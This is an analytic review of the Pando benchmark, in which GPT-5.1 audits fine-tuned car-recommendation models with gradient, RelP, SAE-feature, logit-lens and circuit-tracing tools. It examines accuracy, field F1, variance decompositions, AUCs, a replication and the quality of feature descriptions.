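At depth 4, RelP scores 22.7 points higher than the no-tool condition in F1 but only 3.6 points higher in accuracy. SAE features lead slightly in F1 at depths 3 and 4 and trail at depths 1 and 2, but all four differences are within the margin of error.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the small gain in accuracy to thresholds. GPT-5.1 can't tell from a list of fields where to divide cheap cars from expensive ones. This matters little at depth 1, because all ten cars help locate a single threshold. If the rule depends on price alone, the threshold lies between the highest price in the cheaper group and the lowest price in the more expensive group. Guessing the middle of that gap would miss by about 5 percent of the price range on average, so about 5 percent of cars would get a wrong prediction. Only half of the fields are numeric, so someone who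 always knew the field would be expected to reach about 97.5 percent accuracy, which is close to RelP's 96.6 percent.

A depth-4 tree contains 15 tests, each of which can have its own threshold. Eight of these tests are at the bottom level, so an average of 1.25 of the ten cars reach each one. GPT-5.1 needs at least one car on each side of a threshold to locate it.

Another problem is that ten cars are too few to cover all 16 leaves of a depth-4 tree, so GPT-5.1 never sees the answers for at least six of them. If the leaves are equally common, ten random cars reach 7.6 of them on average, which covers 48 percent of all cars. Even if GPT-5.1 knew all four fields and every threshold from the start, it would have to guess the answers for the other cars, and would get about 74 percent right overall. The same calculation gives 87 percent at depth 3 and 97 percent at depth 2. It doesn't account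 for trees that are simpler than their depth suggests.

GPT-5.1 doesn't identify all the relevant fields with RelP either. At depth 4, it names 46 percent of them, or fewer than two of the four. This may be partly because the prompt calls for a concise rule and cites Occam's razor.

Wang and colleagues found that the best one-field rule for each depth-4 car model is right for 70.5 percent of the cars on average, about 10 points more than RelP's rules. They chose these one-field rules using all 100 answers, so the figure is somewhat higher than an auditor with ten answers could expect. The gap still suggests that finding the most important field and its threshold would help more than a longer list of relevant fields.

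More labelled cars help every method. Zhong and colleagues repeated the test with 3, 5, 20 and 50 cars and found the same ranking of methods each time. They suggest that future versions let the auditor choose the cars, because randomly chosen cars often miss whole branches of a deep tree.

### Models trained to explain themselves

The results for models with explanation training show why the control was necessary. Each cell again gives accuracy, then field F1.

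| Tool | Faithful explanations | Unfaithful explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 81.8, 80.5 | 73.1, 56.2 |
| RelP | 79.4, 75.7 | 78.7, 75.6 |
| Gradient | 75.8, 71.4 | 77.6, 73.7 |
| SAE gradient | 72.0, 58.2 | 74.9, 64.7 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7, 57.0 | 75.5, 65.6 |
| No tool | 73.0, 60.1 | 75.0, 64.2 |

When the models' explanations are faithful, RelP beats the no-tool baseline by 6.4 points, but asking the model through prefill beats it by 8.8. When the explanations are wrong, RelP keeps its advantage over the baseline and prefill falls slightly below it. With only faithful models and no prefill comparison, RelP's 6.4-point lead would have looked like a success for access to the model's internals.

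The unfaithful explanations partly misled GPT-5.1. With prefill, its rules included 21.8 percent of the false fields, versus 15.2 percent expected by chance. The other tools showed no significant bias toward the false fields, as expected, since only prefill passes the model's explanation to GPT-5.1.

Prefill's 81.8 percent may understate how much an auditor could learn from a faithful model, because ten tokens are enough to state "condition = Used" but probably not a reason with three or four fields.

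Models without explanation training can also reveal part of their decision rule when asked for a reason. The used-car model added nothing after "yes, because", but the model that decides by drivetrain, horsepower and colour answered "no, because it is not a 2015 black", which mentions the colour and the irrelevant year. Such partial hints may be why prefill did slightly better on these models than either no tool or SAE features.

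The bottom row of the table helps gauge the size of random differences. GPT-5.1 gets the same kind of information in both columns of that row (ten cars and their answers), but its accuracy differs by 2 points. The two groups of models have different random trees, which alone could explain the difference. Comparing tools within a column is safer because the models and cars are the same.

### Voting over trees

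The no-tool baseline depends on how well GPT-5.1 uses the ten answers. Zhong and colleagues built another baseline that uses neither a language model nor the car model's internals. It generates 200,000 random decision trees of depths 1 to 4 and discards every tree that gets any of the ten cars wrong. The remaining trees vote on each new car.

Tree voting was 77.1 percent accurate on models without explanations, 2.1 points higher than GPT-5.1 with no tool. So the ten answers contain information that GPT-5.1 doesn't use. The comparison somewhat favours tree voting, because it relies on the rule being a decision tree of limited depth, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't know.

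The benefit of gradients looks smaller when compared with this baseline. RelP is more accurate than the baseline by 2.6 points without explanations, 3.1 with faithful explanations and only 0.2 with unfaithful ones. The plain gradient is 0.8 points more accurate than the baseline without explanations, but less accurate with either kind of explanation.

The evidence for gradients is stronger for finding relevant fields than for prediction. Tree voting, which counts a field as relevant if the surviving trees use it more often than the average field, gets an F1 of 68.0 without explanations, compared with 78.4 for RelP and 73.6 for the plain gradient.

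### An automated search for a better auditor

A better way of presenting the tools' output might change these results. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, look for one. It started from a combination of prefill and plain gradients and tried 78 variants of the auditor over about 25 hours, for around $600. It developed these variants on car models without explanations.

The final version reached 82.7 percent accuracy and a field F1 of 85.0 on these models, compared with 80.7 percent and 80.1 for RelP. Its lead in accuracy was 1.4 points on the film and policy models and 0.8 points on models with unfaithful explanations. The accuracy gains are mostly within the margin of error, while the field F1 gains are somewhat more reliable.

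The first improvement was to replace the plain gradient with RelP. Most of the others changed how GPT-5.1 used the information. The agent had a program search for one-field rules that fit the ten cars, told GPT-5.1 to try simple rules first and check its rule against every car, and cut the list of scores to the top four fields per car. The search for one-field rules resembles tree voting and needs no access to the model's internals once the fields are chosen, so RelP doesn't account for the whole improvement.

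Claude Code also tried and discarded more than 45 ideas, including attention weights, probes and three kinds of SAE feature list. This makes it less likely that SAE features failed only because the prompt was badly written. However, the search began with gradients already in the prompt, so it mainly tested whether features add something to gradients. That is a harder test to pass than whether features, presented better, would beat no tool.

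### A rerun with retrained models

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues published a partial replication. They reran nine of the methods on 80 of the original car models without explanations, 20 of each depth. They also trained a second model on each of the 80 rules and ran the methods on the new models.

Repeated runs on the same model can give very different results. With RelP, GPT-5.1 found a depth-1 rule in all five runs. For a depth-3 rule with fuel economy, interior and horsepower, it wrote a different rule on almost every run, and accuracy ranged from 47 to 87 percent. One of these rules depended on whether an odd number of three conditions held, and none of the three involved fuel economy or horsepower. Results for single models, such as the published examples, are therefore weak evidence of how well a tool works. Averages are much more reliable, since even if every model were as variable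 as this one, the average over 240 models would vary by only about one percentage point from run to run.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much each method's accuracy depends on the rule being simple. Among models of the same depth, they correlated the accuracy of the best one-field rule with the accuracy of each method. The rank correlation was 0.76 with no tool, 0.77 with SAE features and 0.78 with circuit tracing, but 0.61 with plain gradients and 0.59 with RelP. So an auditor with SAE features tends to succeed on the same easy rules as an auditor with only the ten answers, while gradients also help with some of the harder ones.

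The original training may have damaged the models in ways that hurt some tools. The original car models scored 14 percent lower than the untrained model on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, and a language model could often tell their step-by-step reasoning from the untrained model's. To address this, Wang and colleagues retrained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the right answer over the wrong one instead of just reproducing the right one. The retrained models followed their rules as well as the originals did and stayed closer to the untrained model.

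The logit lens's accuracy improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Changes in four measures of model quality explained 25 percent of the variation in its gains beyond what depth explained. In one depth-3 model where brand was the main field, accuracy with the logit lens rose from 56 to 76 percent. The word "BMW" had moved near the top of the logit lens's output for cars that got a no because of their brand, and GPT-5.1 now usually included brand in its rule.

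For circuit tracing, the same measures explained 16 percent of the variation, but this result was no longer statistically significant when Wang and colleagues left out certain models one at a time. For SAE features, the measures explained 9 percent, which could easily be due to chance. Damage from fine-tuning may therefore account for some of the logit lens's poor performance in Pando, but there is no good evidence so far that it explains the failure of SAE features.

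## Whether feature scores separate relevant from irrelevant fields

SAE features gave GPT-5.1 no measurable benefit in Pando. Either the feature scores contain no information about which fields matter, or GPT-5.1 failed to find that information among 5,200 features. Accuracy and field F1 can't distinguish these explanations, because both metrics depend on how well GPT-5.1 uses the tool's output. Zhong and colleagues therefore also compared the scores directly with the planted rules, without using GPT-5.1.

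They used the 80 car models without explanation training, and the same ten cars per model that GPT-5.1 had received. For each car, they reduced each tool's output to one score per field. For the plain gradient and RelP, the score is the sum over the field's tokens, as before. For the logit lens, it is the average logit of the field's name, such as "color". For SAE features, it is a total over the features whose descriptions mention the field. They calculated this total for three selections: the features most active at the last token, those with the highest gradient attribution, and those with the highest TF-IDF score, which favours features that are active on this prompt but rarely elsewhere.

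If a score reflects what the model uses, a field should score higher in models whose rule includes it than in models whose rule doesn't.

### Splitting up the variance

Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the rule. Some fields may score high in every model, and some values may score higher than others. A *variance decomposition* estimates how much of the variation comes from each source.

Take two models, one that decides by condition and one that decides by colour, and two imaginary tools.

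| Field | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Condition, when the rule uses it | 9 | 11 |
| Condition, when it doesn't | 3 | 10 |
| Colour, when the rule uses it | 8 | 1 |
| Colour, when it doesn't | 2 | 0 |

Both tools have an average score of 5.5. For tool A, the squared distances from that average add up to 37. Condition averages 6 and colour averages 5, each 0.5 from the overall average, so the choice of field accounts for 4 × 0.5² = 1 of the 37, a share of 0.03. Relevant fields average 8.5 and irrelevant ones 2.5, each 3 from the overall average, so relevance accounts for 4 × 3² = 36, a share of 0.97.

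The total for tool B is 101. The choice of field accounts for 4 × 5² = 100 of this, a share of 0.99, and relevance accounts for 4 × 0.5² = 1, a share of 0.01. Tool B ranks condition first in both models, including the one that decides by colour.

Zhong and colleagues applied this to the five categorical fields. They first measured how much of the variance the field's identity explains, then how much more its value (New or Used, for example) explains, and then how much more relevance explains. The last column of the table shows the remaining variance.

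| Score | Which field | Its value | Relevance | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 | 0.392 |
| Gradient | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 | 0.737 |
| SAE, most active features | 0.102 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.870 |
| SAE, TF-IDF | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.651 |
| SAE, gradient attribution | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.994 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.507 |

Relevance explains more than half of the variance in RelP scores, about a fifth in plain gradient scores, and at most 2.3 percent for any of the other tools. The logit lens and TF-IDF scores are somewhat like tool B's, since they depend much more on which field is being scored than on whether the rule uses that field.

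### Scores in and out of the rule

The average scores show the same contrast. Each cell below gives a field's average in models that don't use it, then in models that do. The SAE columns give the number of features that mention the field.

| Field | RelP | Gradient | SAE, TF-IDF | SAE, gradient attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivetrain | 3.9, 14.0 | 23.8, 59.5 | 2.4, 2.2 | 0.1, 0.2 |
| Condition | 2.5, 9.0 | 14.8, 34.5 | 110.2, 123.2 | 0.5, 0.6 |
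| Year | 7.1, 11.4 | 29.6, 71.9 | 7.2, 7.5 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Price | 7.3, 15.7 | 45.6, 211.0 | 19.1, 23.0 | 1.0, 0.9 |

With RelP, drivetrain scores 3.6 times as high when the rule uses it as when it doesn't. Across all ten fields, this ratio ranges from 1.6 for year to 5.6 for colour. Zhong and colleagues describe the ratio as three to five, which overstates it for year, price and horsepower.

With TF-IDF, condition scores 12 percent higher when the rule uses it, and drivetrain scores slightly lower when the rule uses it. Both changes are small compared with the difference in scores between the fields. An auditor who ranked fields by this score would put condition first for a typical car whatever the rule was, because condition averages 110 even when it is irrelevant, while horsepower, the next highest field, averages about 33 when it is relevant. Condition should be in about a quarter of the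 rules, so the auditor's first choice would be wrong about three times out of four.

The logit lens has a similar problem. When the fields are irrelevant, their average logits range from −10.2 for fuel economy to −1.7 for price, and relevance raises them by only 0.1 to 0.7.

### One field at a time

The *AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant case scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the scores, whereas an average can be misleading when a few scores are very large.

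Suppose the condition field scores 9, 6 and 4 on three cars from models that use it, and 5 and 3 on two cars from models that don't. Pairing each relevant case with each irrelevant one gives six pairs. The relevant case scores higher in all but one (4 against 5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score unrelated to relevance would get about 0.5.

Zhong and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each of the ten fields.

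| Field | RelP | Gradient | SAE, most active | SAE, TF-IDF | SAE, gradient attribution | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Colour | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Drivetrain | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Interior | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Condition | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
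| Year | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Horsepower | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Fuel economy | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Seats | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Price | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

RelP beats the plain gradient on every field, and both do far better than any SAE score. The SAE columns count features. Weighting each feature by its strength instead changes each AUC by at most 0.01.

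With the plain gradient, a field's average score can rise more when it is relevant, yet separate relevant from irrelevant cases less well. Price scores 4.6 times as high on average when it is relevant, but its AUC is only 0.82. Condition scores 2.3 times as high and has an AUC of 0.91. Some very large scores probably raise the average for relevant prices without making the typical case easier to recognise.

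Each AUC is based on about 800 cases (80 models with ten cars each), but cars from the same model probably get similar scores, so it is safer to count them as 80 cases, of which about 20 are relevant. With that many cases, the AUC of an uninformative score would have a standard deviation of about 0.075 and would usually fall between 0.35 and 0.65. Even the plain gradient's lowest AUC, 0.79 for year, is almost four standard deviations above chance. Nine of the logit lens's ten AUCs are between 0.35 and 0.65.

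The exception is colour, where the logit lens has an AUC of 0.22. Models that use colour usually give the word "color" a lower logit than models that don't. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to a bias from pretraining, but all 80 models started from the same pretrained model, so a constant bias would cancel out when comparing them. The average logit is also higher in models that use colour (−3.7) than in those that don't (−4.2). This could happen if a few of the colour models had very high logits, but the cause is unclear.

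### Two ways to score 0.50

TF-IDF has an AUC of 0.52 on condition because its large scores are about as large in both groups. The SAE gradient-attribution score has an AUC of 0.50 on year because it almost never finds a feature for the year, so nearly every comparison is a tie between two zeros. The same is true of fuel economy and interior. The AUC on these fields would also be 0.50 if the model had suitable features but the score didn't count them.

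Ties also help explain the best SAE result, the 0.57 for colour with the most active features. On average, 2.6 of those features mention colour when the rule uses it, and almost none do when it doesn't. If the irrelevant cases all score zero, an AUC of 0.57 means that about 14 percent of the relevant cases score above zero (0.5 + 0.14/2 = 0.57). So features at the last token seem to reveal the use of colour in about one relevant case in seven, which is too few to be much use to an auditor, though a score that depended only on the prompt would not reveal even those. This fits the idea that a model has to move a field's information to the end of the prompt to use it there.

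### What the prompt contains and what the model does with it

Zhong and colleagues distinguish *task representation* (which fields the prompt contains and their values) from *decision computation* (what the model does with them). They explain the results by suggesting that gradients track the computation, while the other tools mostly track the representation.

A feature for the BMW brand is active because the prompt mentions a BMW. The active features are probably similar whatever the rule, because all 80 models read similar prompts and fine-tuning changed only some of their attention matrices. The gradient of Δ, by contrast, depends on every step between a token and the answer. If the model ignores the brand, those steps should pass on little of its influence.

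Guo and colleagues prove a more general result about scores based on observation. Suppose an activation vector has two entries, h₁ and h₂, and h₂ is 1 on every prompt anyone has tried. The rest of the model might compute

F(h) = h₁  or  F(h) = h₁ + 5(h₂ − 1)

The two functions give the same output on all of those prompts, so any score calculated from the activations and outputs is the same for both, whether it is an average, a correlation or the weight of a probe. But setting h₂ to zero leaves the first output unchanged and lowers the second by 5. The derivative with respect to h₂ also differs, at 0 for the first function and 5 for the second.

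This is a realistic concern with small samples. Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven. When they steered a feature, nearly all of the change in the median case lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. An auditor with ten cars has a similarly small sample. Activations can sometimes reveal use, as the colour example shows, but the result means that one can't count on them to do so without further assumptions about the model.

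The explanation works best for the logit lens and TF-IDF. Field identity explains 47 percent of the variance for the logit lens and 33 percent for TF-IDF, but only 10 percent for the most active features. The Pando paper's abstract also mentions a bias towards field values, but field value never adds more than 2 percent to the variance explained, and it adds most for the plain gradient and RelP.

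This doesn't explain why SAE gradient attribution fails. That score selects features by their effect on Δ, so it ought to track the decision computation, but field identity explains only 0.5 percent of its variance. Zhong and colleagues suggest that SAE features don't decompose the gradient well. However, in the removal experiments described earlier, Guo and colleagues found that gradients usually predicted the direction of a single feature's effect, including on Gemma-2-2B. The attributions may therefore be reasonable for individual features but lose their information in the conversion to field scores, which relied here on the text of the descriptions.

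The first two SAE scores in the AUC table don't use the gradient, so they don't test feature attribution. Their results confirm that a feature's activity is a poor guide to whether the model uses it. Only the third score tests the method that supporters of feature attribution recommend, and most of its values are zero.

### Limits of the AUC

Each AUC compares one field's scores across many models, but an auditor with one model needs to compare different fields, for example to learn whether condition matters more than price. A tool could have an AUC of 1 on every field and still rank the fields wrongly in every prompt. Suppose condition always scores 1 when irrelevant and 2 when relevant, and price always scores 10 when irrelevant and 20 when relevant. Each field's scores separate perfectly, but price ranks first even when only condition is relevant.

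The field F1 results partly fill this gap for gradients. GPT-5.1 received scores from only one model at a time, without averages from other models, and 90 percent of the fields it named with RelP were relevant. Comparing scores within a model therefore works fairly well, at least when the scores are averaged over ten cars and combined with the answers.

The AUC also counts a field as relevant for every car if the rule uses it, even when changing that field wouldn't change the answer for a particular car. Suppose the rule is "yes if used and white". Changing the condition of a black car never changes the answer, so a perfect measure of what mattered for each car would give condition a score of 1 on white cars and 0 on black ones. In models that ignore condition, it would always give 0. If half the cars are white, half of the relevant cases would score above every irrelevant case and the other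 half would tie, for an AUC of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

RelP gets an AUC of 0.98 on condition, across rules of all depths. Unless rules like this one are rare, some of its high scores must come from cars where changing the condition would not have changed the answer. These scores can still be correct about Δ, which may change without crossing zero. They help an auditor recover the whole rule, but a high RelP score is weaker evidence of why a particular car was rejected than the AUC suggests.

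### Limits of the variance shares

The share of variance each factor explains depends on the order in which the factors enter. Suppose a score measures relevance perfectly, with 1 for a relevant field and 0 otherwise, and that condition is relevant in three of four models and colour in one. Condition then averages 0.75 and colour 0.25. If field identity enters first, it explains 25 percent of the variance and relevance adds the other 75 percent. If relevance enters first, it explains all of the variance.

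Zhong and colleagues put relevance last, which can only lower its share when it overlaps with field identity in this way. The overlap should be small because they chose the fields for each rule at random. With 80 models and five fields, field identity should explain only about 1 percent of the variance in relevance. A different order would probably change the published shares by no more than a few hundredths, which could double the logit lens's 0.023 but not bring it near the plain gradient's 0.190.

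The choice of fields matters more. Categorical values such as "Used" and "White" are short, so the decomposition largely avoids the problem of long numbers collecting more gradient. Assuming each field is in a quarter of the rules, the published averages give a rough estimate for all ten fields. The table gives the variance due to field identity as a percentage of the variance due to relevance.

| Score | Five categorical fields | All ten fields |
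|---|---|---|
| RelP | 6 | 32 |
| Gradient | 30 | 66 |

The estimates for the categorical fields are close to the published ratios of 6 percent (0.034/0.555) and 28 percent (0.053/0.190). With the numeric fields included, field identity would explain about two-thirds as much of the variance in plain gradient scores as relevance does, compared with less than a third without them. The sharp contrast between gradients and the other tools therefore comes partly from leaving out the fields on which gradients are most biased. The AUCs avoid this problem because they cover all ten fields and compare each field only with itself.

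Training damage may also have affected the logit lens's field scores, as it seems to have affected its accuracy. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 models that other researchers had built from OLMo-2-1B to have harmless quirks. The logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

### The missing graphs

Circuit tracing appears in neither the variance decomposition nor the AUC table. The only evidence against it in Pando comes from the end-to-end test, where GPT-5.1 read a filtered and shortened graph. With that graph, 34 percent of the fields GPT-5.1 named were irrelevant, compared with 31 percent with no tool.

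Zhong and colleagues include an unfiltered version of circuit tracing in their published code, but use the filtered version in the paper. A direct test would take the complete graph for each car, add up the influence that starts at each field's tokens, and calculate an AUC from the totals. This test wouldn't depend on feature descriptions, because it would trace influence back to the tokens. The result could be poor, because the graph treats attention as fixed. Until someone runs the test, we won't know whether attribution graphs separate relevant from irrelevant fields.

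## Whether the fault lies in the features or in their descriptions

Every SAE result in Pando, including the field scores and the rules that GPT-5.1 wrote, depends on the feature descriptions. If a feature encodes the car's condition but its description mentions something else, the score for that field doesn't reflect the feature. The best defence of SAE features is therefore that Zhong and colleagues tested the descriptions, and that the features themselves might still separate relevant from irrelevant fields.

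The printed part of the gradient-ranked list for the used BMW supports this defence. The model decides by condition alone.

| Layer | Attribution | Description |
|---|---|---|
| First | +0.89 | Code structure and related programming concepts |
| First | +0.49 | Structured data representation in code |
| First | −0.44 | Lists of items or elements, often indicated by commas |
| Last | −7.44 | Terms related to artistic or cultural expressions |
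| Last | −6.59 | References to legal or structured standards |
| Last | −5.09 | None available |
| Last | −4.59 | Scientific terminology and references |
| Last | +4.25 | Dialogue or quoted speech within the text |

The description about commas fits the prompt, which separates most of the car's details with commas, but it would also fit the prompt for every other car.

### A score that could hardly succeed

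The gradient-ranked list has about 520 features per car. On average, 0.2 of them mention a given field when the rule doesn't use it, and 0.3 when it does. Numbers this low put a ceiling on the AUC. Suppose a fraction p of the relevant cases have at least one mention. The other relevant cases score zero, so the best they can do is tie with an irrelevant case, which counts as half. Therefore

AUC ≤ p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

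For every field, the fraction p can't be larger than the average number of mentions, because each case counted in p has at least one mention.

| Field | Mentions when irrelevant | Mentions when relevant | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Condition | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Brand | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Colour | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Seats | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Drivetrain | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
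| Horsepower | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Year | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Fuel economy | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Interior | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |

The published averages are rounded, so each ceiling could be 0.02 or 0.03 higher. The ceilings are also generous, because they are calculated as if irrelevant cases never had a mention and no car had more than one. Even so, they average only 0.65, while the plain gradient scores 0.79 on its worst field. Only price had a ceiling high enough for a good score, but slightly fewer features mentioned price when the rule used it.

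A list can lack mentions of condition because the condition features have bad descriptions or because the ranking didn't select them. The TF-IDF list helps distinguish these explanations. It is about as long as the gradient-ranked list and uses the same descriptions, but when the rule uses condition, 123 of its features mention it, compared with 0.6 in the gradient-ranked list. So features whose descriptions mention condition are active on these prompts, but almost all of them rank below the top 20 in their layer by the effect estimated from the gradient.

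The count of 123 may be inflated, however. Almost a quarter of the list is a lot for a field that takes up one or two words of the prompt. Zhong and colleagues don't list which words in a description they count as a mention of a field. When they search GPT-5.1's rules for field names, they count "power" as horsepower. If they also count "used" as condition, a description such as "terms used in contracts" would add to the condition score.

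### Lists that do mention the fields

Critics of SAE features can reply that the other two SAE scores have plenty of mentions and still fail. The table shows the features most active at the last token. Each cell gives the average when the rule doesn't use the field, then the average when it does.

| Field | Mentions | Total activation of those features |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 20.5, 20.6 | 182, 177 |
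| Horsepower | 9.1, 10.0 | 47, 47 |
| Brand | 6.0, 7.1 | 84, 153 |
| Condition | 4.1, 3.4 | 39, 38 |
| Seats | 0.6, 2.6 | 15, 81 |
| Colour | 0.0, 2.6 | 1, 59 |

Price gets 20 mentions in the feature descriptions whether or not the model uses it. One likely reason is that every test prompt ends with "Purchase Recommendation (yes/no):", which could activate features for buying and prices on any car. If so, the descriptions may be accurate, but they match the topic of the question rather than the price field.

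Total activation for colour and seats rises sharply when the rule uses them, but their AUCs barely exceed chance, so the rise must come from a few cases. As estimated earlier, about one relevant case in seven has any colour features at the last token. To produce an overall average of 2.6, those cases must average about 18, which is plausible if similar features recur across the model's 26 layers. If each model behaves similarly on all its cars, those cases come from about three of the roughly 20 models that use colour. In the other models, colour may reach the last token through features with different labels, or the model may have turned it into a yes or no before that token.

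Filtering the TF-IDF list by keyword didn't help much either. On models with faithful or unfaithful explanations, accuracy was about 1.5 points higher with the filtered list than with no tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The filtered list's confidence intervals on these models are about 1.4 times as wide as those of the other tools, which suggests that it was run on only half as many models.

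Zhong and colleagues describe no SAE list that replaced the descriptions, either in their own tests or in the automated search. The variants show that choosing different features doesn't make the approach work while the descriptions stay the same. As noted earlier, the two lists without a ceiling problem don't test attribution.

### What activates a feature and what it adds

The usual descriptions are based on the text that activates a feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* tries to describe features from their weights instead, without any text. For a feature i and a token v, it calculates two scores:

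read(i, v) = Eᵢ · eᵥ
write(i, v) = uᵥ · norm(dᵢ)

Here Eᵢ is the feature's encoder direction, eᵥ is the token's embedding, dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, norm is the model's final normalisation, and uᵥ is the vector the model uses to compute the token's logit. A high read score means the token tends to activate the feature, and a high write score means the feature raises the token's logit. For example, the ten tokens with the highest write scores for one feature in Gemma-2-9B include "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust".

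The paper then counts how many features have a clear set of output tokens. A feature's top ten tokens must have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its effect must be concentrated on a few tokens. About 24 percent of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26 percent in Gemma-2-9B pass all three tests. These percentages depend partly on the choice of thresholds, which are the median values in one layer. More features pass in early and late layers than in the middle, and this pattern hardly changes with other thresholds.

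To check that the write scores predict real effects, the paper removes 100 passing features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. It compares the effect of removing each one with that of removing a feature of similar strength that fails the tests. Removing the passing feature changed the logit more in 88 to 100 percent of pairs. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the failing features. The test measures the effect on a single token, so the failing features may still have large effects elsewhere.

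A feature can change which tokens a later layer attends to from a given token, or how much attention that token receives, without matching any particular word. Fine-tuning changed the query matrices in Pando, so a feature could become important to the decision through the new attention pattern while its description stays the same.

Output-based descriptions would be more accurate for some features, but they wouldn't necessarily help to find input fields. Per unit of activation, a feature's direct effect on the logit difference is roughly write(i, yes) − write(i, no). After the last layer, only the final normalisation and the output step remain, so this is nearly the feature's whole effect. The BMW model's "artistic or cultural expressions" feature would then get a label such as "favours no over yes", which would be correct but wouldn't mention the condition field.

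In the keyword-filtered list for the same car, the highest-scoring printed feature in layer 18 is described as "affirmative answers", and the model does answer yes. The description is correct but doesn't indicate which field led to the answer. Better descriptions may therefore help little in late layers, where features can be about the answer instead of the car.

### Features that stay inactive

A feature can also be inactive on text that fits its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a feature's *sensitivity* in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* as the probability that it activates on text similar to its known examples. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate the feature and asked for ten new ones with the same properties. They measured sensitivity as the share of new passages that activated the feature.

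They deliberately left the feature descriptions out of the prompt. In early trials, including them made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general. The method therefore tests the feature separately from its description.

In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, most features did well. But of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges confirmed that the passages were suitable, rating 79 percent of those that did not activate a feature as indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83 percent of actual examples.

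So about 6 percent of features with good interpretability scores were unreliable. At that rate, a field score would lose only a few of its features. The rate in Pando could be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded about four-fifths of the features they sampled, and the excluded features may be less reliable. Those features were too rare or didn't activate on shortened versions of their own examples. The rate could also be lower, because average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger, and the feature numbers that Zhong and colleagues print are all below 16,384, which suggests a much smaller dictionary.

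### Splitting and absorption

A known cause of some of these failures is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature stays off because a more specific one activates in its place. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that fails to activate when an "algebra" feature does.

The training loss encourages the SAE to combine parts that occur together into one feature. Suppose the activation vector for a used car contains a part p for the condition of goods and a part q for being used, each of length one and at right angles to each other. With a separate feature for each part, the SAE needs two active features, whose activations add up to 2. With one feature along p + q, it needs only an activation of √2, or about 1.41, which gives the same reconstruction at a lower penalty. The general condition feature then stays off for used cars, and a search for "condition" would miss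 the active feature if its description is "second-hand goods".

In *feature splitting*, one broad concept becomes several narrower features. The year field might activate features for recent dates, for four-digit numbers and for 2016, and perhaps only the first has a description that mentions years. Splitting can also remove a field from a list of top features. Suppose the condition field adds 1.8 to the logit difference. A single feature with that attribution would easily make the top 20 in its layer. If the effect is split across six features with attributions of 0.3 each, all six could miss the list, while an unrelated feature with an attribution of 0.5 stays on it.

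Adding up all the features that carry a field would solve the second problem, but this requires knowing which features they are. Both effects could plausibly explain low mention counts, but Zhong and colleagues did not measure how often either one occurs for the fields in Pando.

### Would better descriptions be enough?

The share of bad descriptions gives a rough idea of how much they could explain. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a post on the forum LessWrong, checked the first 50 features of a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. The descriptions came from Delphi, a widely used library for labelling features. They judged 19 of the 50 inadequate:

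- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input when the feature was really about the model's next word.
- Two were wrong. For example, one feature responded to words about television, but the description attributed its activity to the word "on".
- Three were unclear or too long.

The remaining 31 were adequate. If the attributed features in Pando represented individual fields and had descriptions of this quality, a list of 520 should mention fields far more often than it does. The average is only two or three mentions per car across all ten fields combined. Bad labels at this rate therefore can't fully explain the low counts. More likely, many of the attributed features don't correspond to a single field and may respond instead to the format of the prompt, to combinations of fields or to the answer.

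This estimate is rough because the first 50 features in one layer may differ from the features with the highest attributions. Those with the highest attributions probably include more features that mainly affect the next word, and the automatic descriptions were most often wrong about that kind of feature.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also tried to improve the descriptions. They built an agent that writes test passages, steers the model with the feature and revises its explanation. On 27 features, the agent scored 81.6 percent on average, slightly below Delphi's 83.8 percent. Human experts with access to the same kinds of tools scored 67.6 percent. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) also propose replacing the usual single pass with an agent that works actively towards an explanation.

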